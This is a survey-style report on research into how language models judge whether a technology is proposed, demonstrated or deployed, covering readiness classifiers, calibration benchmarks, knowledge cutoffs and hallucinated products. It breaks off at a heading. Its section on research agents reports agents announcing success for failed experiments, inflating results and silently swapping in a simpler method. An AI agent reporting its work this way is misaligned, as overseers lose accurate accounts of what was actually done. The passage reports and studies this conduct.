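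When 22 models read the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately, but their ordinary answers differed more from their judgements. Building each answer from Astra's own yes-or-no judgement and its separate checks of the cited papers raised its share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Other AI models labelled the answers, and most of the questions were about machine learning. Even so, a model could get full marks on a test that asks only for a one-word status, yet rarely give users that judgement in its ordinary answers.

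Few checks of summaries directly test how they describe a technology's maturity. A checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a related question on whether the summary turns a hypothesis, preliminary finding or speculative idea into an established fact. This covers the distinction between *proposed* and *demonstrated*. A similar question on whether the summary turns a trial into regular use would cover the distinction between *demonstrated* and *deployed*.

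### How models rate general statements

Models might write broad conclusions because they treat such conclusions as better supported. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested this with 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine. Each was written as a generic, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". The raters were 192 laypeople, 240 people with advanced degrees, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, run 50 times each. They used five-point scales to rate how widely each finding applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to engage with it further.

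The table shows how far each group's ratings of the generic versions differed from those of laypeople.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Both models rated the statements higher than laypeople did, and laypeople rated them higher than the specialists did. The researchers had expected laypeople to give the highest ratings.

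The past tense also had less effect on the models than on people. People generally rated past-tense findings as applying less widely than generic ones, and psychologists lowered their ratings much more than laypeople did. The models lowered theirs less than laypeople did, or not at all. If that carries over to technology, a model may treat "the sensor found leaks" and "the sensor finds leaks" as much the same claim.

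Peters and colleagues also asked people and language models how best to report a single statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its runs, compared with 6% of the people who made a choice. Most people preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". DeepSeek was closer to the human responses, choosing that wording in 56% of its runs and the past tense in 40%.

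High ratings may be right. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related research, and some of the findings, including the one about statins, are well supported by other evidence. The study had no correct answers to compare the ratings with. It also never asked the models to summarise anything, so it offers only a possible explanation for the broad summaries. A useful follow-up would include invented findings, about which a model could have no background knowledge.

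### How RAIL rates a description

Even when a summary keeps a claim intact, somebody still has to decide which stage the evidence supports. RAIL, a classifier that Vasquez and colleagues published in August 2026, tries to do this automatically. It reads a description of an AI project and gives it a level on their nine-level version of the technology readiness scale. Eight copies of a language model, which they call "experts", each do a narrow task, and ordinary code combines the results.

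The evidence expert looks for the most realistic setting in which the technology has worked. Levels 1 to 4 range from principles with no experiment to components working together in a controlled setting. Level 5 requires real data from the intended use, and level 6 requires the technology to work as part of a larger system, in front of people outside the research team. Levels 7 to 9 require the real operating environment. Vasquez and colleagues used the setting rather than performance scores partly because descriptions usually mention the setting.

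Plans don't raise a project's readiness level, however firm they are, so "We will install the system in ten hospitals next year" adds nothing. This rule turns the distinction between *proposed* and *demonstrated* into an instruction. If the evidence could fit either of two neighbouring levels, the project gets the lower one. The maturity of a project's parts doesn't count either, so a new medical tool built on a widely used language model gets no credit for that model's popularity.

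*The caps.* Six more experts each look for one kind of weakness:

- an unclear purpose or no criteria for success
- missing data
- poor or unmeasured data quality
- unresolved legal questions about the data
- missing specialist knowledge
- a poorly chosen or poorly tested algorithm

An expert that finds a weakness caps the project at level 6 or level 4, depending on severity, and must quote the passage that shows the problem. If the description doesn't mention the expert's subject, the cap stays at 9, which has no effect. The experts don't see each other's responses.

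*The minimum.* The program then takes the lowest of these numbers:

Recommended level = min(evidence level, six caps, regulatory limit)

The regulatory limit is level 7 for a project in a regulated field with no stated certification, and level 9 otherwise. A medical device without approval therefore can't be rated above level 7, whatever its makers say about its launch.

*The chief expert.* A last copy of the model reviews everything and proposes its own level:

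Final level = min(chief expert's level, recommended level)

The chief expert can confirm or lower the recommendation, but not raise it. The program records the chief expert's objections to a cap but keeps the cap. Vasquez and colleagues added this restriction because, in early trials, a single model doing the whole job gave impressive results more weight than a stated weakness. A final reviewer with full authority could have made the same mistake.

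### One thesis from start to finish

One rated project was a 2023 thesis on detecting tomatoes in images, which the evidence expert put at level 5. The data quality expert then found a sentence in Spanish saying that the real validation set was not balanced between its classes. A validation set is the data used to check a model's performance, and the classes are the categories the model has to tell apart. If nearly all the images show one class, a model can score well while failing on the others.

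The expert quoted the sentence and set a cap of 4. Since 4 is also the lowest cap available, the other five couldn't change the outcome:

Recommended level = min(5, 4, …) = 4

The chief expert confirmed it, and the thesis received a final rating of level 4. Using the same rules in a single pass, the same language model had missed the sentence and rated the thesis 5. With a prompt based on Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' AI version of the scale, it had rated the thesis 7, the level for a prototype in real operation.

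### What ten theses can show

Vasquez and colleagues rated ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institution in four ways.

| Method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One model, original TRL prompt | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| One model, AI-adapted TRL prompt | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| One model, RAIL's rules | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| RAIL | 4.5 | 3–5 |

With the AI-adapted prompt, the model rated six of the ten theses at level 7. Student projects seldom get that close to regular use, so these ratings are probably too high. In one of the six, the student had reconstructed a single object with a real camera in a laboratory. The model noted that testing only one object left doubt about wider use, but still rated the thesis at 7. In Zyskind's study, too, a model stated the right reservation and then gave an answer that didn't reflect it.

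Most of the improvement came from the rules. Giving a single model RAIL's rules lowered the average from 6.2 to 4.7. Splitting the work between a panel of eight experts lowered it only to 4.5, by reducing two theses by one level each. The original TRL prompt also averaged 4.7, without RAIL's rules or the panel. The panel takes about six times as long as the single model, 131 seconds per thesis instead of 22, but it provides a quotation for every cap, which lets a person check the reasoning.

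The rating of a thesis about image segmentation shows a weakness in the design. The thesis's author had put the model online, and the evidence expert rated this as level 7, a prototype in real operation. Vasquez and colleagues call that reading debatable, because a public web address doesn't mean that anybody uses the service. A cap lowered the rating to 4, but it corrected the mistake only by coincidence, since none of the six caps concerns whether people use the technology. The chief expert is meant to catch such errors, but it never lowered a rating in the cases that Vasquez and colleagues examined.

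The larger limitation is that no specialists rated the theses, so nobody knows which levels are correct. All the ratings came from a single run of one fairly small model, Qwen3 32B. Eight copies of the same model also share its weaknesses, even if they can't see each other's answers. Another language model, Gemini Pro, had condensed the experimental sections before they were rated. If it changed tenses or dropped conditions, as models did in the summary studies, RAIL was rating claims the students never made.

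The test is less informative about the three-stage distinction than the averages suggest. Levels 4 to 8 all count as *demonstrated*, so the difference between 4.5 and 6.2 would mostly disappear. The exception is a thesis tested only in simulation, which was rated level 3 under RAIL and level 5 under the AI-adapted prompt. If the technology was meant for physical use, it was arguably still *proposed*. None of the four methods rated any thesis above level 7, so the test can't show whether RAIL recognises deployed technology.

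It might not, because RAIL can't rate a system above level 4 if a description says that the legal status of its data is unresolved. A chatbot with millions of daily users and an open lawsuit over its training data would get the same level as the tomato detector. The evidence ladder and the rule about intentions would suit a test of maturity status well, but the caps would need a separate score.

### Other automatic ratings and forecasts

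An earlier system was tested against expert ratings. Vasquez and colleagues describe a conversational assistant, published by Betancourt and colleagues in 2025, that estimates a project's technology readiness level by talking to the user about it. Betancourt and colleagues built it by fine-tuning LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 2,500 examples about readiness levels. On eight real prototypes, it matched the experts exactly on four and came within one level on three more.

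With eight cases, a success rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 84%. Prototypes also tend to fall in the middle of the scale, so a program that always gave the same middle level might do fairly well. An error of one level matters little between levels 5 and 6, but between 8 and 9 it could mean describing a finished product as one in regular use. RAIL and the assistant have never rated the same projects, so their results can't show which is better.

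Other programs estimate maturity without reading about individual projects. Vasquez and colleagues cite one that fitted growth curves to the publications, patents and grants for 31 technologies and predicted readiness levels from them. Another sorted 136 technology trends into three bands, "watch", "prepare" and "act", with 84.9% accuracy. These bands are advice on how to respond and don't correspond to the proposed, demonstrated and deployed stages, since a company might want to act on a technology that is still only proposed. Counts of papers and patents also measure attention as much as maturity, which is a problem in research on the hype cycle too.

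Forecasting is a different task from summarising research or rating its readiness. In *Can We Predict Innovation?*, Hazem and Kazuyuki (2025) tested whether models could predict the step from research to a product on the market. Most existing pretrained models did poorly, but fine-tuning and adding information about the research both helped. A model that does badly at this could still be good at saying what is on sale today, which requires current information rather than prediction. A model that forecasts well would still have to keep its forecasts out of its answers about the present. For example, it shouldn't describe a battery as on the market because the battery has a 90% chance of getting there next year.

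## Tests of models judging untested proposals and scientific evidence

Predicting whether an idea will work differs from knowing whether anyone has shown that it works. A new version of a familiar battery is still *proposed* until somebody builds and tests it, even if an engineer gives it a 95% chance of success. Likewise, a material that most physicists would have doubted is *demonstrated* once a laboratory has measured the claimed effect.

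A model that confused plausibility with maturity would overstate the maturity of ideas that sound promising. For example, it would say that a device works because the design makes sense. It could also understate the maturity of results that sound unlikely. Which error is more common would depend partly on whether models are too generous or too harsh towards untested ideas, and two benchmarks from 2026 suggest opposite answers. Neither benchmark required models to state a technology's maturity, so the results apply to such judgements only by analogy.

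### Research plans with the results removed

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell good research plans from poor ones before anyone runs the experiments. A plan is "sound" here if its experiments could properly test the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis turns out to be wrong.

Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, from 2022 to 2026. Reviewers there score a paper's soundness separately from its novelty or presentation. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and mostly agreed with each other. They labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was 3 or more and weak if it was 2 or less, and dropped those in between.

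Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrote each paper as a proposal. Its instructions ruled out phrases such as "we show" and "outperforms" but allowed "we propose" and "we hypothesize". The proposals therefore presented finished work as untested, the reverse of the usual exaggeration. Other models split each proposal into single claims and checked them against the paper. A proposal stayed in the benchmark if the paper supported at least 70% of its claims. The final set has 1,099 proposals, of which 641 are sound and 458 are weak.

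Twelve models classified every proposal under two prompts. The standard prompt was a request for a reasoned assessment. The strict prompt added an instruction to choose "low" unless the plan was clearly rigorous. The table shows how many proposals some of the models approved.

| Model | Weak, standard prompt | Sound, standard prompt | Weak, strict prompt | Sound, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
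| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

The strict prompt prevented most of the wrong approvals, but it also made the models reject nearly two-thirds of the sound plans. It made them stricter overall without making them better at telling sound plans from weak ones. On average, the models were 18 percentage points more likely to approve a sound plan than a weak one under the standard prompt, and 16 points more likely under the strict prompt.

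Claude Opus 4.6 may not be an exception, even though its gap grew from 25 points to 39. A better pass mark can widen the gap even if the model scores every proposal the same as before, because a very low pass mark lets through nearly everything, including proposals the model rates as worse. GPT-5.4 had the widest gap under the standard prompt, also 39 points, but rejected every proposal under the strict one. The strict prompt told models to prefer "low" when information was incomplete, and a short proposal always leaves something out. GPT-3.5 switched from one bias to the other in much the same way when researchers told it to choose "not a fact" if in doubt.

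### Could the labels be wrong?

The reviewers had read the full papers, and good results may have made a plan look better than it was. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 65% of the plans that these researchers judged weak.

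The percentages published by Ho and colleagues imply that the twelve researchers agreed with the reviewer-based labels on about 260 of the 327 proposals, approving roughly 58% of those labelled sound and 8% of those labelled weak. Ho and colleagues don't compare this 50-point gap with the models' results, but it is wider than any model achieved on the same proposals. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a gap of 38 points. Twelve people are a small sample, but the proposals seem to contain enough information for better judgments than the models made.

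The wording of the question may explain some of the models' leniency. The standard prompt defines a weak plan as one with a vague or trivial hypothesis, missing controls, poor measures or "fundamental flaws". A model could reasonably pass a mediocre plan under that definition, even though reviewers had marked it down.

One proposal described a speech system that would be cheaper to run than its rivals but included no measure of running costs. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission but still approved the plan. The ratings of student theses showed the same pattern.

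Ho and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- *Memory of the papers.* Masking the names of methods changed the results by about one percentage point, and models were just as lenient towards 2026 papers, which were probably too recent to be in their training data.
- *Inattention.* GPT-5.4 approved 77% of a group of 100 sound proposals. After the researchers swapped in datasets and measures from an unrelated field, it approved 1%. It could therefore detect gross mismatches, but missed or excused subtler faults.
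- *Training to be agreeable.* A version of Qwen3.5 that had only been through pretraining approved 81% of the weak plans, the same as the version fine-tuned to follow instructions.
- *Lack of background.* A system that searched earlier literature still approved about two-thirds of the weak plans at its strictest setting.

The comparison of the two Qwen versions covers only one model family, but it suggests that the leniency existed before anyone trained the model to please users. All 12 models are now several releases old, and newer versions may do better.

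### Hypotheses with evidence attached

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested models on their benchmark, EDB-Bio. It covers how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Each item states a hypothesis that a real experiment tested but hides the result. The model receives up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and estimates the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis.

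One item concerns whether the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence shows that the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cells and raised it by a similar amount in skin cells, but includes no results for stomach cells. The hidden experiment found that the drug raised the gene's activity there too. Similarly, a technology may have succeeded in some related uses and failed in others without being tested in the use in question. It would then be *proposed* for that use, even if the related results were encouraging.

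Half of the 6,000 test hypotheses were supported. Answering 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.250. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.288, both slightly worse than that.

Igoe and colleagues call the models "underconfident", meaning that hypotheses turned out to be supported more often than the models' probabilities implied. "Pessimistic" would be clearer, because much of the time the models gave a low probability to a true hypothesis instead of hedging around 50%. In those cases they were too sure that the hypothesis was false.

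Both models still ranked the hypotheses fairly well, although their probabilities were miscalibrated. Given a random pair of one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Opus 5 gave the supported one the higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74%.

The selection of test items may explain much of this. About 9% of measurements in the original drug data were significant, and 9.7% of the tested pairs in the gene data were positive, but Igoe and colleagues selected items so that half were supported. A model whose estimates reflected how rarely such effects occur would start from about 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, instead of even odds. If the evidence made a hypothesis four times as likely to be true as false in the balanced test, that model would give it odds of 4 to 9, or 31%, when the right answer was 80%.

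The results for each field fit this explanation. Opus 5's stated probabilities were off by more than 0.3 on average in the drug and gene data. In the genetic data, which come from a catalogue of mostly positive findings, they were off by only about 0.08, and the model's Brier score of 0.202 beat the constant guess.

Telling the models to start from 50%, however, improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse. Either the base rate isn't the whole explanation or the models couldn't apply the instruction properly. Igoe and colleagues had more success with a formula that shifts and stretches a model's probabilities to fit known outcomes. It cut Opus 5's Brier score from 0.277 to 0.200 with almost no change in its rankings. The formula requires past cases with known answers from the same field, which may not exist for a new technology.

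### Training with a proper scoring rule

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring probabilities in which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating its true estimate. The Brier score is one. Suppose that a hypothesis has a chance q of being true and the model states p. Its expected penalty is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the penalty is lowest when p equals q. A reward for correct yes-or-no answers doesn't train the model to distinguish a 60% chance from a 99% chance, because "yes" is the best answer in both cases.

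Igoe and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, using 32,000 training items from each field, and called the result Ibis0. Two versions write out a probability, one immediately and one after some reasoning, and were trained with rewards based on the Brier score. A third version, the "classifier", outputs a single number instead of text and was trained with a different proper scoring rule.

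The table gives three measures: the Brier score, the chance of ranking a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one, and the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

| Model | Brier score | Correct ranking | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 before training, immediate answer | 0.334 | 66% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 74% | 0.26 |
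| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% | 0.24 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 77% | 0.03 |
| Ibis0, after reasoning | 0.207 | 73% | 0.03 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 82% | 0.07 |

After training on the task, a fairly small classifier beat two much stronger models. The comparison favored the classifier, because its training items had the same even split as the test and the larger models received no such training. With the same correction applied to every model's probabilities, the classifier still led Opus 5, but by 0.171 to 0.200.

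Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third to see what carries over to an unfamiliar field. The classifier kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration, but almost none of the improvement in telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. In the genetic data, it did slightly worse at telling them apart than the untrained model. Its Brier score was better than that of always predicting 50% only in the gene data, where it was 0.234.

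Even the improvement in calibration may be less general than it looks. Half the hypotheses in each of the three fields were true, so the classifier may mainly have learned to centre its probabilities on 50%, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge. A field in which 5% of hypotheses are true would be a harder test. For technology, this suggests that training on one industry could teach a model a suitable range of probabilities for that industry, but wouldn't give it the knowledge needed to rank products in another.

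Ibis0 also helped to choose experiments. A program that used Ibis0's probabilities to calculate which result would be most informative gained about 2.5 times as much information from its first choice as the best model that picked an experiment directly. The Ibis0 classifier was also used to measure the information gained, which somewhat favored that program. When asked to pick an experiment directly, Ibis0 did no better than the other models.

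### How much one more result should count

A model also has to change its estimate by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Igoe and colleagues found that every model overreacted to individual results. Before training, Qwen3's immediate answers moved about eight times as far as the outcomes justified, although random variation in its answers inflates that figure. The version of Ibis0 that answers immediately came closest to moving by the right amount. The classifier's final probabilities had the best Brier score, but it still overreacted considerably to individual results.

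Counting the same evidence twice is a related mistake. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 medical evidence that included two publications from a single clinical trial. When asked directly, the model distinguished the second report from independent evidence every time, across three sets of documents. But when it had to weigh the evidence as a whole, it gave the second report too much credit in all 15 attempts.

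A model could easily make the same mistake with technology news, because one press release can lead to several stories. If it counted each story as a separate success, it could become far too sure that a device works, or mistake a single demonstration for regular use.

### Why one test finds optimism and the other pessimism

The two benchmarks differ in almost every respect that could affect the direction of the errors.

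| | SoundnessBench | EDB-Bio |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could these experiments test the idea? | Did an experiment support the hypothesis? |
| What the model reads | The authors' own description of their plan | Results of related experiments |
| Source of the right answer | Reviewers' scores | A measurement |
| Share of positive cases | 58% | 50%, but about 10% in the original data for two fields |
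| Form of answer | One of two categories | A probability |
| Typical error | Too many approvals | Probabilities too low |

The source of a text could strongly affect how generously models judge it. Authors write research plans to persuade, and the plans can still be persuasive with the results removed. EDB-Bio's evidence consists of neutral entries with numbers, many of which report no clear effect. If the source is the main factor, models should be most generous with company announcements and more cautious with test data. Researchers could check this by presenting the same hypotheses in both styles.

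The form of the answer probably matters less. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that a model was also very optimistic when it gave probabilities. It estimated its chances of resolving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures at 62% on average, then resolved nine of them, about 10%, for a Brier score of 0.351. But it ranked a conjecture it later resolved above one it didn't about 71% of the time, so here too the ranking was much better than the probability estimates themselves.

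The conjectures were much harder than the model's estimates implied, while EDB-Bio contained many more true hypotheses than a biologist would expect. Because of these opposite base rates, a model that gave middling or low probabilities everywhere would look optimistic on the conjectures and pessimistic on EDB-Bio. Its average error would reflect the choice of questions more than any general tendency to overrate or underrate new ideas.

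*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on questions about world events from a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. All five were overconfident, and only one did better than a forecast that gave the overall frequency for every question. Overconfidence here includes being too sure that something won't happen, so it isn't the same as optimism.

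Asking a model to compare ideas avoids some of these problems, because the model doesn't need to know how often ideas succeed in general. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models fine-tuned to predict which of two research ideas would get better results outperformed leading models without that training. But an idea predicted to do better is still only a proposal, and a model has to judge each technology's maturity status correctly and separately.

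### Agents that announced success

Research agents are programs that use language models to plan and run experiments with little supervision. They have to distinguish *proposed* from *demonstrated* in their own work, because they report whether their experiments worked. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine learning idea to a finished paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the work and evaluated the results, while Claude models wrote and ran the code and drafted the text. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a conference for papers with AI systems as first authors.

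The agents repeatedly reported success when experiments had clearly failed. When drafting papers, they described limited results as "seminal contributions" or the first work of their kind. Trehan and Chopra trace part of the problem to the evaluating agent, which relied on the coding agent's optimistic reports instead of the raw records of the experiment.

An agent could also end up testing something other than the original idea. One plan combined a learned simulation of the world with a method for searching through possible actions. When training ran too slowly, the coding agent switched to a simpler, standard method. If the new program had worked, it would have demonstrated the simpler method, and the combination would have remained a proposal. A reader of the agent's final report might not learn of the switch.

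In another case, the agents tested a hypothesis even though the existing method they were comparing against performed 95% below its published level, so beating it would have proved very little. The successful paper reports that a method for detecting attacks on chatbots often fails, which shows that the system could produce a negative result. But people helped edit the text, partly to tone down exaggerated claims.

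Trehan and Chopra suspect that the cause is training on human feedback, which rewards models for being agreeable. The Qwen comparison in SoundnessBench counts somewhat against this, because the model was equally lenient before such training. But judging someone else's plan is a different task from reporting on one's own work, and errors in the two could have different causes. Trehan and Chopra's study shows that agents can make this error but not how often current ones do, because it covers only four attempts, gives no count of false reports and uses models from 2025.

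Trehan and Chopra recommend that evaluators work from raw logs and measurements. Similarly, looking for the test result behind an announcement would help with ordinary questions about technology.

### Is publication bias to blame?

Journals publish successes much more readily than failures, and many researchers never write their failures up. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) argues that language models inherit this bias and so predict success for too many experiments. Lee cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome.

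The bias could affect a maturity status in two ways. If a proposed technology fails when someone tries it and nobody publishes the failure, the proposal still looks promising and untested. If a published success later fails to replicate, a model that learned mainly from the early papers may still call the result established. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it. The early literature was coherent and positive, but a large study across many laboratories found little support for the theory.

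Chauhan measures the distortion as the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful, minus the share that are actually true or replicate. For psychology, the estimate is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan then suggests that AI research systems could make the bias worse by favouring positive evidence when they search for papers, write about them and evaluate the results:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

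These three factors are Chauhan's rounded guesses, based on related research such as Peters and Chin-Yee's study of summaries. Nobody measured them in a working research system, so their product illustrates how small biases could compound but isn't a finding.

Lee's paper has no experimental results either, but it proposes a direct test. Models would estimate the chance of success of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, given only what was known at the start of each, such as the drug, the disease and the design. Lee predicts that the models will overestimate the chances of the trials that failed, and that showing them similar failed trials will help. Nobody appears to have published results from such a test since the paper came out in April 2026. The nearest evidence Lee cites is a 2025 study in which adding failed chemical reactions to a model's training data improved its predictions.

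The two benchmarks give the theory mixed support. The pretrained Qwen model's leniency is consistent with a cause in the training text. The low probabilities in EDB-Bio fit less well. Biology journals also favour positive results, so a model that had simply learned their success rate should have been too optimistic. But most of the drug and gene hypotheses concern routine measurements that no journal would report one by one, so a model could predict correctly that most such effects are absent and still overrate the kind of idea that gets its own paper.

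Researchers could also use Lee's clinical trials to test whether models mistake promising drugs for proven ones. For each drug, they could ask how likely the trial was to succeed and, separately, whether anyone had shown before it began that the drug worked in patients. Among drugs with the same earlier evidence, the second answer should not depend on how promising the drug looks. If a model answered "yes" more often for drugs to which it gave a higher chance of success, it would be presenting a forecast as an established result.

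## Out-of-date knowledge of products and of AI itself

A model can interpret its training data correctly and still name the wrong stage, because the data ends at the training cutoff. If a product was in testing at the cutoff and went on sale a month later, the model's answer that it is in testing became wrong at launch. The launch doesn't change the model, so it keeps giving that answer with the same confidence.

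Training data also underrepresents the last months before the cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years after it happens. Suppose a company announces a headset 25 months before the cutoff and starts selling it 24 months later. If writers produce the same number of pages about it every month, 96% of the text (24 of the 25 months) dates from before anyone could buy it.

New collections of text also contain old pages. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found many models' knowledge to be older than their stated cutoffs suggest. According to that research, the causes were duplicates that developers had failed to remove and outdated pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

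### Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

Pęzik and colleagues built a test to find the real limit of a model's knowledge. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped those about the same story and had a language model turn them into some 8,400 candidate questions. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers people could not have predicted, about seven for each week. One question was who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They rejected predictable questions, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

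Each model answers all the questions from memory and may write "I don't know". Another model scores the answers from 0 to 2 for how well they match the correct ones. Its scores agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions. A statistical program puts the scores in date order and looks for dates when the average drops sharply. It applies a penalty for each additional drop it identifies, so that it ignores ordinary ups and downs.

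| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff stated by the model | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
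| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The models' own statements about their cutoffs are the least reliable. Of the 23 models whose developers published a cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date than the developer, six gave the same date and none gave a later one. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, which is almost three years too early. ChatGPT gave the same date in 2023, so GPT-OSS-120B may have learned it from quoted ChatGPT conversations, though this is a guess.

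The knowledge cutoffs that developers state tend to be too late. GPT-OSS-120B's scores drop ten months before its stated cutoff, and Kimi K2's last drop comes six months before its own. The cutoff measured from these drops is more useful to someone asking about a product, since a model won't learn what went on sale in spring 2024 from a few stray documents dated that July.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that double drops may come from separate rounds of training. But eleven of the models, from nine companies, have their first drop between 19 and 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have finished a round of training in the same week. The questions may get harder at that point, or a source that many companies use may have less material from then on. The early drops are therefore weak evidence about any one model's training. The later drops are much clearer. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged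 1.25 before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards.

When asked about events past the limit of their knowledge, some models say they don't know and others guess. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after its last drop. GPT-OSS-120B declined 32%. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, declined only 13%, although few of its answers were right.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap between training cutoff and release can now be very short. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5, released in mid-2026, has a stated cutoff of May 2026. A short gap makes a model's knowledge more current at release, but that knowledge still becomes outdated over the months people use the model.

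### Knowledge from after the cutoff

Researchers often test forecasting by asking a model about events after its stated cutoff, assuming it can't already know what happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn against this assumption in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Developers publish the cutoff date so that users know when answers become unreliable, but they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later.

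The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, responded that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, which fits its stated cutoff of October that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this may have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a visit in October.

A developer can also use standing instructions to give a model facts from after its training cutoff. The instructions for one version of Claude, which had a cutoff of November 2024, reportedly included Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

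These findings are compatible with the measured cutoffs, because a model's solid knowledge can end months before the stated date while small amounts of later news still reach it. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as the safe limit, as long as nobody updates the model or its instructions afterwards.

### Products that did not exist

Old training data should make a model miss new products, but models have also treated nonexistent products as real. In Tom's Hardware's *Google and Bing AI Bots Hallucinate AMD 9950X3D, Nvidia RTX 5090 Ti*, the editor Avram Piltch describes asking Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023 to choose between computer parts that he had made up by continuing the manufacturers' numbering. Bard recommended one imaginary graphics card over another, gave prices of $2,499 and $1,999, and described the more expensive card as harder to find.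 It also supplied shopping links for two imaginary processors, which led to irrelevant pages. Bing Chat gave the processors the specifications of models already on sale.

ChatGPT replied that its training data ended in 2021 and didn't include the parts. Bard usually got phones right, and said that the iPhone 18 wasn't out yet. Both systems are now obsolete, but a name that continued a familiar series was enough for Bard to treat a product that hadn't been announced as already on sale.

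A model can make the same mistake about one feature of a real product. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) describes a case at Soundslice, an app that turns photographs of sheet music into playable music. ChatGPT had told users that the app could also read guitar tablature typed in plain text, which it couldn't. People began uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that contained such tablature. According to Holovaty, quoted in PC Gamer's *Gaslight-driven development*, five to ten of these images arrived every day for a month or two. The company eventually built the feature.

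That made ChatGPT's statement true. A tester who checked it a month later would have marked it correct, although it had no basis when ChatGPT first made it. Newer training data wouldn't have prevented the error, because there had been no launch at that point.

Holovaty thought his company was the first to build a feature because an AI had wrongly said it existed. By January 2026 the programmer Steve Yegge was doing this routinely. In a passage that Willison quotes in *36 posts tagged "hallucinations"*, Yegge describes watching which commands AI agents wrongly assumed his software had, and adding them until nearly every guess worked.

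### Real products treated as fiction

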